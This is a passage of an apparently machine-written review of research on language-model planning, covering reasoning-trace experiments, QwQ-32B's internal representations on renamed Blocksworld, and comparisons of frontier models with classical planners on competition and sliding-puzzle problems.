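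### Harder problems and web-trained models

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) distinguishes two explanations of why traces raise accuracy. A trace may contain facts and intermediate results that the model uses, or writing it may simply give the model more computation before it answers. The swapped traces favour the second explanation, because their facts were about another maze. They might also have helped during training by teaching the model how the grid works, such as which cells are neighbours.

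A later experiment shows that content matters more on some problems. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a study that shares two researchers with the maze work, trained models of 124 million parameters on school-maths problems generated by a program. The program records which quantities each answer depends on, so it can check every step. Training problems needed up to 15 operations. These are the percentages of correct answers:

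| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces scored 82%, while the model trained without traces scored 88%, so the swapped traces didn't help. On long problems, both scored close to the 15% that always answering zero would get, and training on correct traces led to far better results. The scrambled traces kept the right names and numbers but put them in an unreadable order. The model trained on them never wrote a valid trace, but it still did much better than the model trained without traces. So traces can contain useful content even when a person or a checker can't follow them.

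Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the mazes gave a different result because the unfamiliar ones changed the layout within a grid of the same size, whereas longer maths problems need more steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They calculate upper limits on how many dependent computations a network can do in sequence without writing down anything interpretable. Beyond that limit, it has to pass intermediate results through its text. Classical planning problems with long solutions may well be more like the long maths problems, because each action changes what the next one can do.

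A trace that the model needs can still contain errors. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correctly trained model's right answers followed invalid traces. But that figure overstates the mismatch between traces and answers. Of those 750 invalid traces, 352 could not be parsed and another 353 contained an error that did not change the answer, usually because the wrong quantity the model used happened to have the right value.

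The Arizona State group also tried its maze experiment on Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on web text, with the A* operations written out in formulaic English. The percentages of valid plans were:

| Further training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Scattered walls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
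| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The group sees this as preliminary support for extending its findings to web-trained models, because the model trained on swapped traces improved so much. But training on paths alone did at least as well on every kind of maze except the last, where almost nothing worked. The improvement therefore seems to come from the correct paths in the training data. Correct traces raised the score on the depth-first mazes from 78% to 99%, but swapped traces did not help. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen's earlier training may have included mazes, which would leave less for any trace to add.

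Some web-trained models do benefit from meaningless text. A row of dots didn't help the model that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that dots, numbers and letters helped DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. A later version, Kimi K2.5, solved 28.7% of equation problems without filler and 39.2% after writing 25 dots. The dots help only when they come between the question and the answer, as one would expect if the model computes while writing them. These tasks need only a few intermediate values, so the result doesn't show that dots could replace the trace for a long plan.

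These findings support the position paper's narrower claim that a correct answer doesn't prove that the steps before it are valid or that the model used them. They don't show that traces in general are meaningless. A model trained to write irrelevant logs has been taught to separate its trace from its answer, whereas reinforcement learning lets a reasoning model keep whatever text helps it. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position, that the tokens are an important part of the process leading to the answer but don't faithfully explain it. According to Quanta Magazine, every researcher it interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller models, might not apply to the newest ones. Internal states provide better evidence about a web-trained model working on a planning problem, and researchers have since examined them in a model solving renamed Blocksworld.

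## Inside a reasoning model solving renamed Blocksworld (2026)

The plans that o1-preview wrote for renamed Blocksworld do not show whether it worked from the rules or recognised the familiar puzzle despite the new names. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, looked for evidence inside QwQ-32B, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone can download. They found that the model's internal encoding of a word such as "attack" changes over thousands of tokens of reasoning, until it resembles the encoding of the same action under other names. They have much weaker evidence that this change helps the model solve problems.

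Qwen, a group at the Chinese company Alibaba, released the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B in March 2025. Its performance is close to that of DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, according to the announcement quoted in *5th March 2025* (Willison, 2025).

### Scores on four-block problems

The researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, used 300 Blocksworld problems with four blocks. They wrote each one in ordinary words, in the original Mystery Blocksworld words, and in 14 further sets of names that Claude had made up. These are the percentages solved with the first two:

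| Model | Kind | Ordinary words | Mystery words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | standard | 21 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | standard | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 92 | 18 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 81 | 8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | reasoning | 66 | 10 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | reasoning | 48 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 96 | 35 |

Kharlapenko and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently did better than standard ones. But on both problem sets, GPT-4.1 with a chain-of-thought prompt beat the two R1-Distill models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output. Nemotron often formatted correct answers wrongly, which lowered its score on the ordinary problems.

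QwQ wrote about 3,600 tokens per ordinary problem and 16,200 per renamed one. The researchers limited each attempt to 24,576 tokens, so QwQ may have failed some problems because it ran out of tokens.

The renaming was also less thorough than in earlier tests. The prompt printed in the appendix renames every action and fact but still calls the objects "Block A", "Block B" and so on, whereas Valmeekam and colleagues had written "object a". The word "Block" is a fairly strong hint that the puzzle is Blocksworld, but it evidently did not make the problems easy, since QwQ still failed on about two thirds of the renamed ones.

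### A vector for each action

At each of its layers, a language model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token it has read or written. The vector for "attack" depends on the text that came before it, so it can change as the reasoning goes on. To follow these changes, Kharlapenko and colleagues did the following for each action:

1. Take 40 reasoning traces that use the same set of names, and go to the same point in each, say 7,000 tokens in.
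2. Find every mention of the action's name in the preceding 100 tokens. Average the vectors within each mention, then across all mentions in the 40 traces.
3. Centre the result by subtracting the average of the vectors for all four actions. This removes what the four have in common and leaves what sets this one apart.
4. Average the centred vectors for the same action across the different sets of names. "Attack", "illuminate" and "plant" all stand for picking up a block, so their everyday meanings should largely cancel out and leave the action's role in the puzzle.

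If *r*(*a*, *N*) is the vector for action *a* under the set of names *N*, then steps 3 and 4 are

*c*(*a*, *N*) = *r*(*a*, *N*) − average of *r* over the four actions

*m*(*a*) = average of *c*(*a*, *N*) over the sets of names

The group repeated this every 200 tokens and at every layer, and did the same for facts such as "province" and "harmony".

The method comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025). They arranged ordinary words on a hidden grid and showed Llama 3.1 8B a long random walk between neighbouring words. As the walk went on, the model's vectors for the words came to mirror the grid's layout.

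### Different names, similar vectors

The researchers compared vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Early in QwQ's traces, the vectors for one action under different names were not very similar. Their similarity then rose until about 7,000 tokens and levelled off. At that stage QwQ usually stopped examining single actions and began to chain them together. In the deeper layers, the vectors clustered by action, whatever the action was called.

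The study also emphasizes that vectors for *different* actions became steadily less alike. This adds almost no information, because the four centred vectors always sum to zero. If they have similar lengths, the average similarity between different actions must equal minus one third of the similarity between matching actions, so it has to fall when the similarity between matching actions rises.

In the traces with ordinary names, the vector for "pick up" at first bore almost no resemblance to the averaged vector from the renamed problems, but it grew more similar as QwQ reasoned. So the vectors for both "attack" and "pick up" were moving towards an encoding that neither word had at the outset, and QwQ was not simply replacing "attack" with the everyday meaning of "pick up".

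This doesn't rule out recognition altogether. QwQ may have learned a specialised encoding of Blocksworld in training that becomes active once the model has worked through enough of the puzzle. A domain with newly invented rules, resembling no known puzzle, would be a better test than a renamed version of Blocksworld.

Convergence doesn't guarantee success either. The vectors also converged in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which solved only 8% of the problems with the original Mystery words.

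### Adding the late vectors early

A vector can change during reasoning without affecting the answer. To find out whether these changes mattered, the researchers used steering, which means altering a model's internal vectors while it runs. They took the vectors that QwQ had reached at 7,000 tokens on 40 problems it had solved, and inserted them between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of its traces on 100 other problems. At each mention of an action or fact, at one chosen layer, they replaced the existing vector *h* with

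*h*′ = ⅔*h* + ⅓*v*

where *v* is the late vector, and rescaled the result to the original length. QwQ then carried on reasoning from there. If the late vectors contain a better understanding of the puzzle, having them early should help.

The study's summary says that steering raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. (The starting figure is 33% rather than 35% because it covers only the 100 test problems.) That result is for the original Mystery words at whichever of four layers worked best. Without steering, QwQ averaged 25% over the 14 sets of names in this test, and the average changes were far smaller. They are in percentage points:

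| Layer | Late vectors from the same names | Vectors averaged over all names | Random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | +1.6 | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 | – |
| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 | – |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 | – |

A gain of 1.8 points means fewer than two extra problems solved per hundred. Three of the eight results with late vectors are statistically significant individually (both results at layer 20 and the averaged vectors at layer 40), but none would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. All eight are positive, which is mildly encouraging, but they come from the same problems and so are not independent. The researchers altered at most a thousand tokens of a trace that was typically sixteen thousand tokens long, so a large effect would have been surprising.

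In a control reported in an appendix, the researchers deliberately mismatched the vectors, so that, for example, the word for picking up a block received the vector for stacking. Around the middle layers this lowered accuracy, as expected if the vectors carry the actions' roles. From layer 30 onwards, the wrong vectors helped about as much as the right ones. The gain at layer 40 may therefore depend little on which action each vector represents. The researchers acknowledge the puzzle and note that they ran this control on fewer layers and sets of names.

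Removing the vectors gave somewhat better evidence. QwQ's accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower (standard error 1.1) when the group subtracted each action's own late vector between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 than when they subtracted mismatched ones. Under a slightly different setting, the gap was 2.3 points. These differences are also small, but the control is the right one here because both conditions disturb the model in much the same way.

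In another test, the researchers entirely replaced the vectors for action and fact names with versions built from the averages. They report that QwQ lost little accuracy, and conclude that it can work with an abstract encoding that contains no trace of the particular word. But QwQ also kept reasonable accuracy when they gave every action the *same* vector, so the small loss alone is weak evidence. QwQ had the rules in its prompt, and after token 4,000 it could reason without interference for many thousands of tokens. The relevant comparison is again with mismatched vectors, and accuracy was only a few points higher with the correct ones.

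### Which words were hardest

All the sets of names describe the same puzzles, yet QwQ's accuracy varied enormously between them. The group later added five sets, some of which appear here:

| Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved (%) |
| --- | --- |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48 |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33 |
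| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5 |

Kharlapenko and colleagues' explanation is that related words, such as gardening or courtroom terms, suggest a competing interpretation that the model has difficulty ignoring. Inserting random vectors in the earliest layers raised accuracy slightly, which is consistent with this explanation because noise there might weaken the words' usual meanings.

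The explanation fits most of the low scores but not the result for the cooking words, which are as coherent as the gardening words but scored slightly above average. Scores also depend on whether a word's ordinary meaning matches or contradicts what it stands for in the puzzle. In the set that begins with "release", every verb means roughly the opposite of its action, so "release" stands for picking up and "grasp" for putting down. In the set that scored 48%, "unburdened" stands for a clear block and "hollow" for an empty hand, which are decent clues.

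Of the names used in these studies, the invented words, such as "flixate" and "grample", are the closest to the neutral labels that the tests of GPT-4 and o1 lacked. They are pronounceable and suggest nothing in particular, yet QwQ solved only 29% of the problems that used them, compared with 96% in ordinary words. Misleading meanings can make a renamed problem much harder, but even without them, performance is far below its level with familiar names.

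When actions were renamed with random strings, QwQ's traces ran to about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. In them, QwQ explicitly identified the task as Blocksworld and translated the strings into ordinary actions. The researchers suspect that its training data included a version of Mystery Blocksworld, and they left this set out of their analysis of the vectors. Their suspicion is plausible, but QwQ may only have needed to know ordinary Blocksworld, because random strings look like a code to be deciphered and the prompt still called the objects blocks.

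The researchers saw no such recognition in the traces for other names, and take this as a sign that QwQ was really working those problems out. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model can use something it never writes down, as the small maze-solving models did when they produced correct paths after irrelevant search logs.

### The same change in the base model

Kharlapenko and colleagues also fed QwQ's traces to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that Qwen trained further to make QwQ. The base model's vectors converged in much the same way, but a little more slowly, even though it solved none of the renamed problems on its own. They conclude that language models in general adapt their encodings to context, and that reasoning models add the long text that makes this adaptation possible.

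This bears on the Arizona State group's argument that traces need not mean anything. The text of the trace was enough to move a second network's vectors in the same direction, so it contained usable information about what the actions do. But the result also weakens the link between these vectors and reasoning. Whatever an action is called, its name appears in similar sentences; "attack", for instance, appears just before the word for stacking. A network trained to predict text would pick up this pattern whether or not it could plan.

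Other comparisons of base and reasoning models have found similar results. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) extracted a vector from a base model. Adding it to the corresponding reasoning model made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. QwQ fits that account less well than a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone, so QwQ's training may also have taught it some new mechanisms.

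A model may also encode a structure and be unable to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the random walks over a hidden grid of words, then gave examples of a simple rule, such as moving two squares down. Four open models encoded the grid in their internal vectors but mostly failed to apply the rule, getting about 40% correct on the smallest grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason at length first, had some success when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. The task is harder than Mystery Blocksworld in one respect, because the models had to infer the structure from examples, whereas a planning prompt states the rules.

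Kharlapenko and colleagues could not determine whether the base model was able to use what it had encoded. They steered it with QwQ's vectors and saw no noticeable improvement, but the base model broke down on texts of that length anyway.

### Tracking the state, and searching

To plan, a solver must know what "attack" does and also keep track of which blocks are clear at each step. The averaged vectors cannot show this tracking because they mix mentions from many different states. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, tested for such tracking in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model that they had trained on planning problems. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from the model's internal vectors. The probes could identify which actions were allowed at a given step and some facts about the current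 state, but not others. Some of the models encoded the difference between valid and invalid actions but did not reliably give the valid ones higher probability. It is unknown whether QwQ keeps a similar record when the names are strange.

The study also does not show that QwQ searches. The researchers read traces from QwQ and DeepSeek's models and report that the models work backwards from the goal, try out actions, assemble a plan, and rebuild it when they find a conflict. This describes the text of the traces, and in games the text can be a poor guide to what determines a move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models playing a version of four-in-a-row. When they deleted everything a trace contained about the chosen move, three models changed their move in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs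 about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper lookahead made almost no further difference. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives cases from a smaller board game in which a model miscounted the pieces in its trace and still chose the best move.

These findings may not carry over to classical planning, because a planner has to produce every action up to the goal, while a player can choose a good move without looking far ahead. Four-block problems could not show whether they do, since the table-first method solves them without search.

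## Frontier models against competition planners (2025-2026)

QwQ's renamed problems had four blocks, while competition problems can have hundreds and come from very different domains. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested three reasoning models and the planner LAMA on 360 such problems. GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA 204. The researchers later enlarged the study and retitled it *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. In the May 2026 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, more than any of three planners. Earlier in 2025, the same three researchers had written in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that language models "fail to plan reliably".

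### The problems and the prompt

The eight domains come from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which planners practise on each domain before the test. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new instances per domain, with sizes similar to those in the competition:

| Domain | Task | Largest instance | LAMA's longest plan (actions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | Stack blocks | 477 blocks | 1,194 |
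| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 252 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor in a pattern | 899 tiles | 62 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in an elevator | 470 passengers | 1,438 |
| Rovers | Collect samples, take images and transmit data | 29 rovers | 1,194 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 78 boxes | 860 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 474 spanners | 21 |
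| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 49 vehicles | 212 |

PlanBench's Blocksworld instances, by comparison, have three to five blocks.

The prompt addresses the model as "a highly-skilled professor in AI planning" and gives it the domain and the instance in PDDL. Two solved examples follow, one from Logistics and one from Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Neither domain is among the eight tested, though Transport, which is tested, is much like Logistics. The prompt ends with a checklist that includes using only actions from the domain file and making sure each action is allowed at that point in the plan. In a second version of every problem, random strings replace the names of all actions, facts and objects.

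Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA normally keeps improving its plan until time runs out, but here it stopped at the first plan it found.

### A small lead over the best planner

These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 360:

| System | Kind | Ordinary names | Random strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
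| Gemini 3.1 Pro | reasoning model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | planner | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning model | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning model | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | standard model | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar were among the leading planners in the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is small, and its score could easily change by that much in a second run. With random strings, Gemini was three problems behind. The word "rival" in the study's title fits these results better than "beat" would.

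The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0 to 20 to 205, with the last increase taking four months, from April to August 2025. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the jump, as it did the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on PlanBench. The prompt also told the models to provide only the plan. A reasoning model can still think before answering, but a standard model has to write the first action immediately, so GPT-4.1's score probably understates what it could do with a chain-of-thought prompt. With such a prompt, it had solved 92% of Kharlapenko and colleagues' four-block problems.

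These scores don't support the original claim of emergent reasoning, because the two standard models solved almost nothing and every model that did well was a reasoning model.

The scores refute the claim that language models cannot write correct plans without help. Several valid plans in the first version of the study had more than 500 actions. To get a 500-action plan right half the time, a model can make only about one mistake in 720 actions. o1-preview had made about one mistake in 21 actions on Blocksworld problems with up to 20 blocks.

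### Where the models lead and where the planners do

The first version of the study gives these results by domain, out of 45, with ordinary names:

| Domain | LAMA | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 28 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| Floortile | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Miconic | 45 | 27 | 23 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
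| Sokoban | 21 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 |
| Transport | 33 | 16 | 22 | 27 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA overall only because of Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 83 problems to LAMA's 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122. The enlarged study found the same general pattern, with models doing best in Childsnack and Spanner and planners doing best in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban.

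Spanner is difficult for LAMA because the planner's estimates of the distance to the goal ignore delete effects. In this domain a spanner works only once, and the worker walks a one-way path to a gate where the loose nuts are. If actions deleted nothing, one spanner could tighten every nut, so the estimate gives LAMA no reason to pick up more than one. A worker who reaches the gate with too few spanners cannot go back. This is why LAMA's longest plan in the domain has only 21 actions. A person who reads the rules would pick up every spanner on the way. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems.

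Childsnack is hard for planners for a different reason. Before searching, most planners list every possible action, and each way of making a sandwich combines a particular sandwich, a portion of bread and a portion of filling. With 284 of each, there are almost 23 million combinations, most of them equivalent, and a planner can run out of memory or time listing them. A language model can skip this step and use the next available portion of bread.

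The models do lead in these two domains, but their lead depends on weaknesses in particular search methods. The planners could easily have come out well ahead on a different selection of domains.

### Recipes and search

In five of the eight domains, a short recipe solves every ordinary instance. In Blocksworld, it is the table-first method. In Miconic, the elevator can fetch one passenger at a time, and in Transport, a vehicle can deliver one package at a time. In Childsnack, the cook makes the gluten-free sandwiches first so that their ingredients don't run out. In Spanner, the worker collects every spanner and then walks to the gate.

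The other three domains need more care. Pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a robot in Floortile can paint itself into a trap. Rovers allows a solver to take the goals one at a time, but each goal needs a rover with the right equipment and a route across the map. Grouping the domains this way gives these percentages of problems solved:

| Domains | LAMA | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
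| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five with a short recipe | 62 | 59 | 60 | 74 |
| Floortile, Rovers and Sokoban | 48 | 18 | 16 | 29 |

All three models did much better in the domains with a recipe. The gap is only suggestive, because instances in different domains are not equally hard, but LAMA's scores fell much less in the domains without one. A high total on this benchmark is therefore better evidence that a model can find or remember a recipe and follow it than that it can search.

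Katz and colleagues, five planning researchers mostly at IBM, make a similar point about Blocksworld. They warn against drawing conclusions about all of planning from problems that a fixed two-stage strategy can solve. Testing on new instances doesn't remove the concern, because a model can apply a memorised strategy to them.

Whether a domain has a simple recipe doesn't fully explain GPT-5's results. Miconic has one of the simplest, yet GPT-5 failed on 10 problems there while LAMA solved all 45. Writing a plan with more than a thousand actions is difficult for a model even when no search is needed. In Floortile, GPT-5 solved as many problems as LAMA, including three that LAMA could not. A year earlier, o1-preview had solved none of ten Floortile problems. GPT-5 either looks further ahead than o1-preview did or has found a safe order for painting a floor, but we can't tell which from valid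 plans alone.

### An earlier comparison with other domains

Only a few months before Corrêa and colleagues' first version, another comparison had put the planner far ahead. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, tested nine models on 93 problems from competitions held between 2000 and 2014. They work on robotics at the Austrian Institute of Technology, and wanted to know whether a robot could rely on a language model's plans. Fast Downward solved 97.9% of the problems within ten minutes each. The best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, both solved 63.4%:

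| Domain | Problems | Fast Downward (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking (%) | o1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 14 | 100 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Blocks | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Elevator | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Satellite (taking images) | 20 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Tidybot (tidying a house) | 19 | 89.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The models were older than GPT-5, but the domains also differed. Plans in Elevator, which Corrêa and colleagues call Miconic, averaged about ten actions here, and both models solved every problem. Barman plans averaged almost 99 actions, and the robot has to empty and clean glasses and a shaker in the right order. In Tidybot, the robot has a limited reach and objects block one another.

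The later study's eight domains don't include Barman or Tidybot, so it can't show how far newer models have closed the gap on this kind of problem. In 2024, Wang and colleagues also found that o1-preview couldn't solve Barman problems.

Goebel and Zips used published problems, some of them 25 years old, and suspected that training data explained the high scores in Elevator, where even standard models did well. Contamination could only have raised the models' scores, so it makes the failures in Barman and Tidybot more striking. The output format may have lowered scores, because every action needed a written reason and a statement confirming it. This made long plans much longer to write, and the two Gemini models sometimes reached their output limit before finishing.

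### Domains that Gemini recognised

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems with random strings for names than with ordinary names. Its reasoning traces show that it still recognised four of the eight domains, much as QwQ recognised Blocksworld despite random strings.

Gemini lost seven problems in the four domains it recognised and seven in the four it did not. If its high score depended on recognition, it should have lost many more in the unrecognised domains. This is good evidence that Gemini can work from the stated rules, and much stronger than any for o1-preview, whose score fell steeply when the names changed.

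The equal losses are less precise than they look, because each figure is a net total from single attempts. In the first version, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine fewer problems overall with random strings, but it solved 32 fewer in four domains and 23 more in the others, including seven more in Blocksworld and nine more in Spanner. Random strings should not make a problem easier, so the gains may be chance, or they may have come from longer reasoning, since Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more reasoning tokens when the names were scrambled. A reasoning trace that doesn't mention the domain is also weak evidence that the model failed to recognise it.

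Katz and colleagues doubt that renamed domains are a reliable test of language models, because meaningless or misleading names may impair a model for reasons unrelated to planning. This objection is a reason to discount a model's failures on renamed domains, but not a success like Gemini's.

### Guarantees and resources

*Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) draws on decades of planning competitions to set out rules for testing language models as planners. Corrêa and colleagues explicitly followed three of these rules by using an independent validator, generating new instances and comparing the models with a strong planner. Two other rules are harder to satisfy when one of the planners being compared is a language model.

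One approach is to compare systems that offer the same guarantees. LAMA is sound and also complete, which means that with enough time and memory it will find a plan whenever one exists. A language model is neither. VAL can supply soundness by rejecting invalid plans, but the model may still never find a plan that exists, and after a rejection the user can't tell whether another attempt would succeed. In practice, completeness is of limited use on large problems, since LAMA failed on 156 of the 360 within its limits. Allowing only one attempt also put the models at some disadvantage, because a user with a validator could keep asking until a plan passed. For a model that succeeds two times in three, this would often work quickly.

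The other rule is to give every system the same hardware and limits, but the hardware in this comparison was very uneven. Each planner ran on one CPU core. DeepSeek R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors, more than a hundred times the planners' memory limit. Google and OpenAI don't disclose their models' hardware. Time was less of a problem, because GPT-5 always answered within the planners' 30-minute limit and Gemini 2.5 Pro within ten minutes. R1 went over the limit on a handful of renamed problems, but all of those answers were wrong.

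More memory might help planners in domains like Childsnack, where the list of possible actions is enormous. More time would probably help less, because search time often grows exponentially with problem size. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer by giving planners and a language model the same 180 seconds on each of 102 Blocksworld problems, but the planners and the model ran on unequal machines, so their computing resources still differed.

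Corrêa and colleagues describe the models as orders of magnitude less efficient than planners. That is hard to dispute for hardware and energy, but the difference in price can be smaller. GPT-5's experiments cost about $100, or 14 cents for each of the 720 ordinary and renamed problems, and R1's cost $9.13, or a little over a cent each. o1-preview had cost 42 cents per problem on far smaller instances. If a processor core rents for five cents an hour, running a planner for its full 30 minutes costs 2.5 cents, which is more than R1 costs per problem. However, planners solve many problems in seconds, at almost no cost.

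### Plan length

Coverage treats a plan with twice as many actions as necessary as equal to the shortest one. The competitions have a score that does not. If *c** is the cost of the best known plan for an instance and *c* is the cost of the plan a system found, the system scores

*c** / *c*

for that instance, and zero if it found no plan. When every action costs the same, a plan of 50 actions scores 0.8 if the best known one has 40. Katz and colleagues recommend this score wherever any valid plan is acceptable but shorter ones are better.

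LAMA might not have the advantage on such a score. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) compared models with LAMA on Blocksworld problems of increasing difficulty. As the towers grew, LAMA's plans became longer than necessary, while Gemini 3.0 often found the shortest possible plan until the problems were large enough that it sometimes failed. The study also restated the problems as abstract operations on graphs, to check that the models weren't relying on the familiar picture of blocks on a table.

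Newer models have produced the opposite result on sliding tiles. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, gave seven models four-by-four puzzles in October 2026 and asked for the shortest complete plan, without tools. Some boards had up to three blocked cells. The main set had 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, and a harder set had 80 boards that need 50 or 60. Each model tried every board three times:

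| Model | Valid plans (%) | Shortest plans (%) | Average extra moves in valid plans | Valid plans, harder set (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 26.7 | 8.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 24.0 | 9.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0 | 30.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5 | 0 | 28.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 0 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
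| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 11.7 |

Less than a year earlier, GPT-5-Thinking had solved about 8% of three-by-three puzzles when given only the rules. The three strongest models of late 2026 solved every puzzle on a larger board without making an illegal move. The two sets of puzzles also differ in difficulty in other ways, but a rise from 8% to 100% leaves little doubt that the models improved.

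The models' plans became less efficient as the puzzles got harder. On boards that need 40 moves, Astra's average ratio of shortest to actual plan length was 0.63, which corresponds to a plan of roughly 63 moves. On the harder set, its plans were on average 71 moves too long, which made them more than twice as long as necessary.

The choice of boards makes this waste surprising. Cheng and Ling used only boards with a solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place, so that they knew the shortest length for certain. A solver never has to push a tile out of position on these boards, which is usually the hard part of a sliding puzzle. A program could find the shortest solution by considering only moves that bring a tile closer and backing up from dead ends. The models may instead have placed the tiles row by row, much as people do, which always works on an ordinary board but takes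 many extra moves. Cheng and Ling recorded only the moves, so they can't confirm this.

Katz and colleagues would object to this measurement. They argue that counting how often a system finds the shortest plan is meaningless if the system can't guarantee one, because finding any plan and finding a provably shortest one are different computational problems. They are right if the goal is a guarantee, but the unnecessary steps in a model's plans are still informative about how it plans. They suggest that even a model that never fails isn't comparing many alternatives.

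### Problems with no solution

None of the competition instances tested whether a model can recognize that a goal is unreachable. A planner can, in principle, prove this by exhausting every reachable state. Language models did poorly at recognizing unreachable goals in earlier tests, and Goebel and Zips report the opposite mistake, in which o1 sometimes concluded after reasoning that a solvable problem had no solution and so gave no plan.

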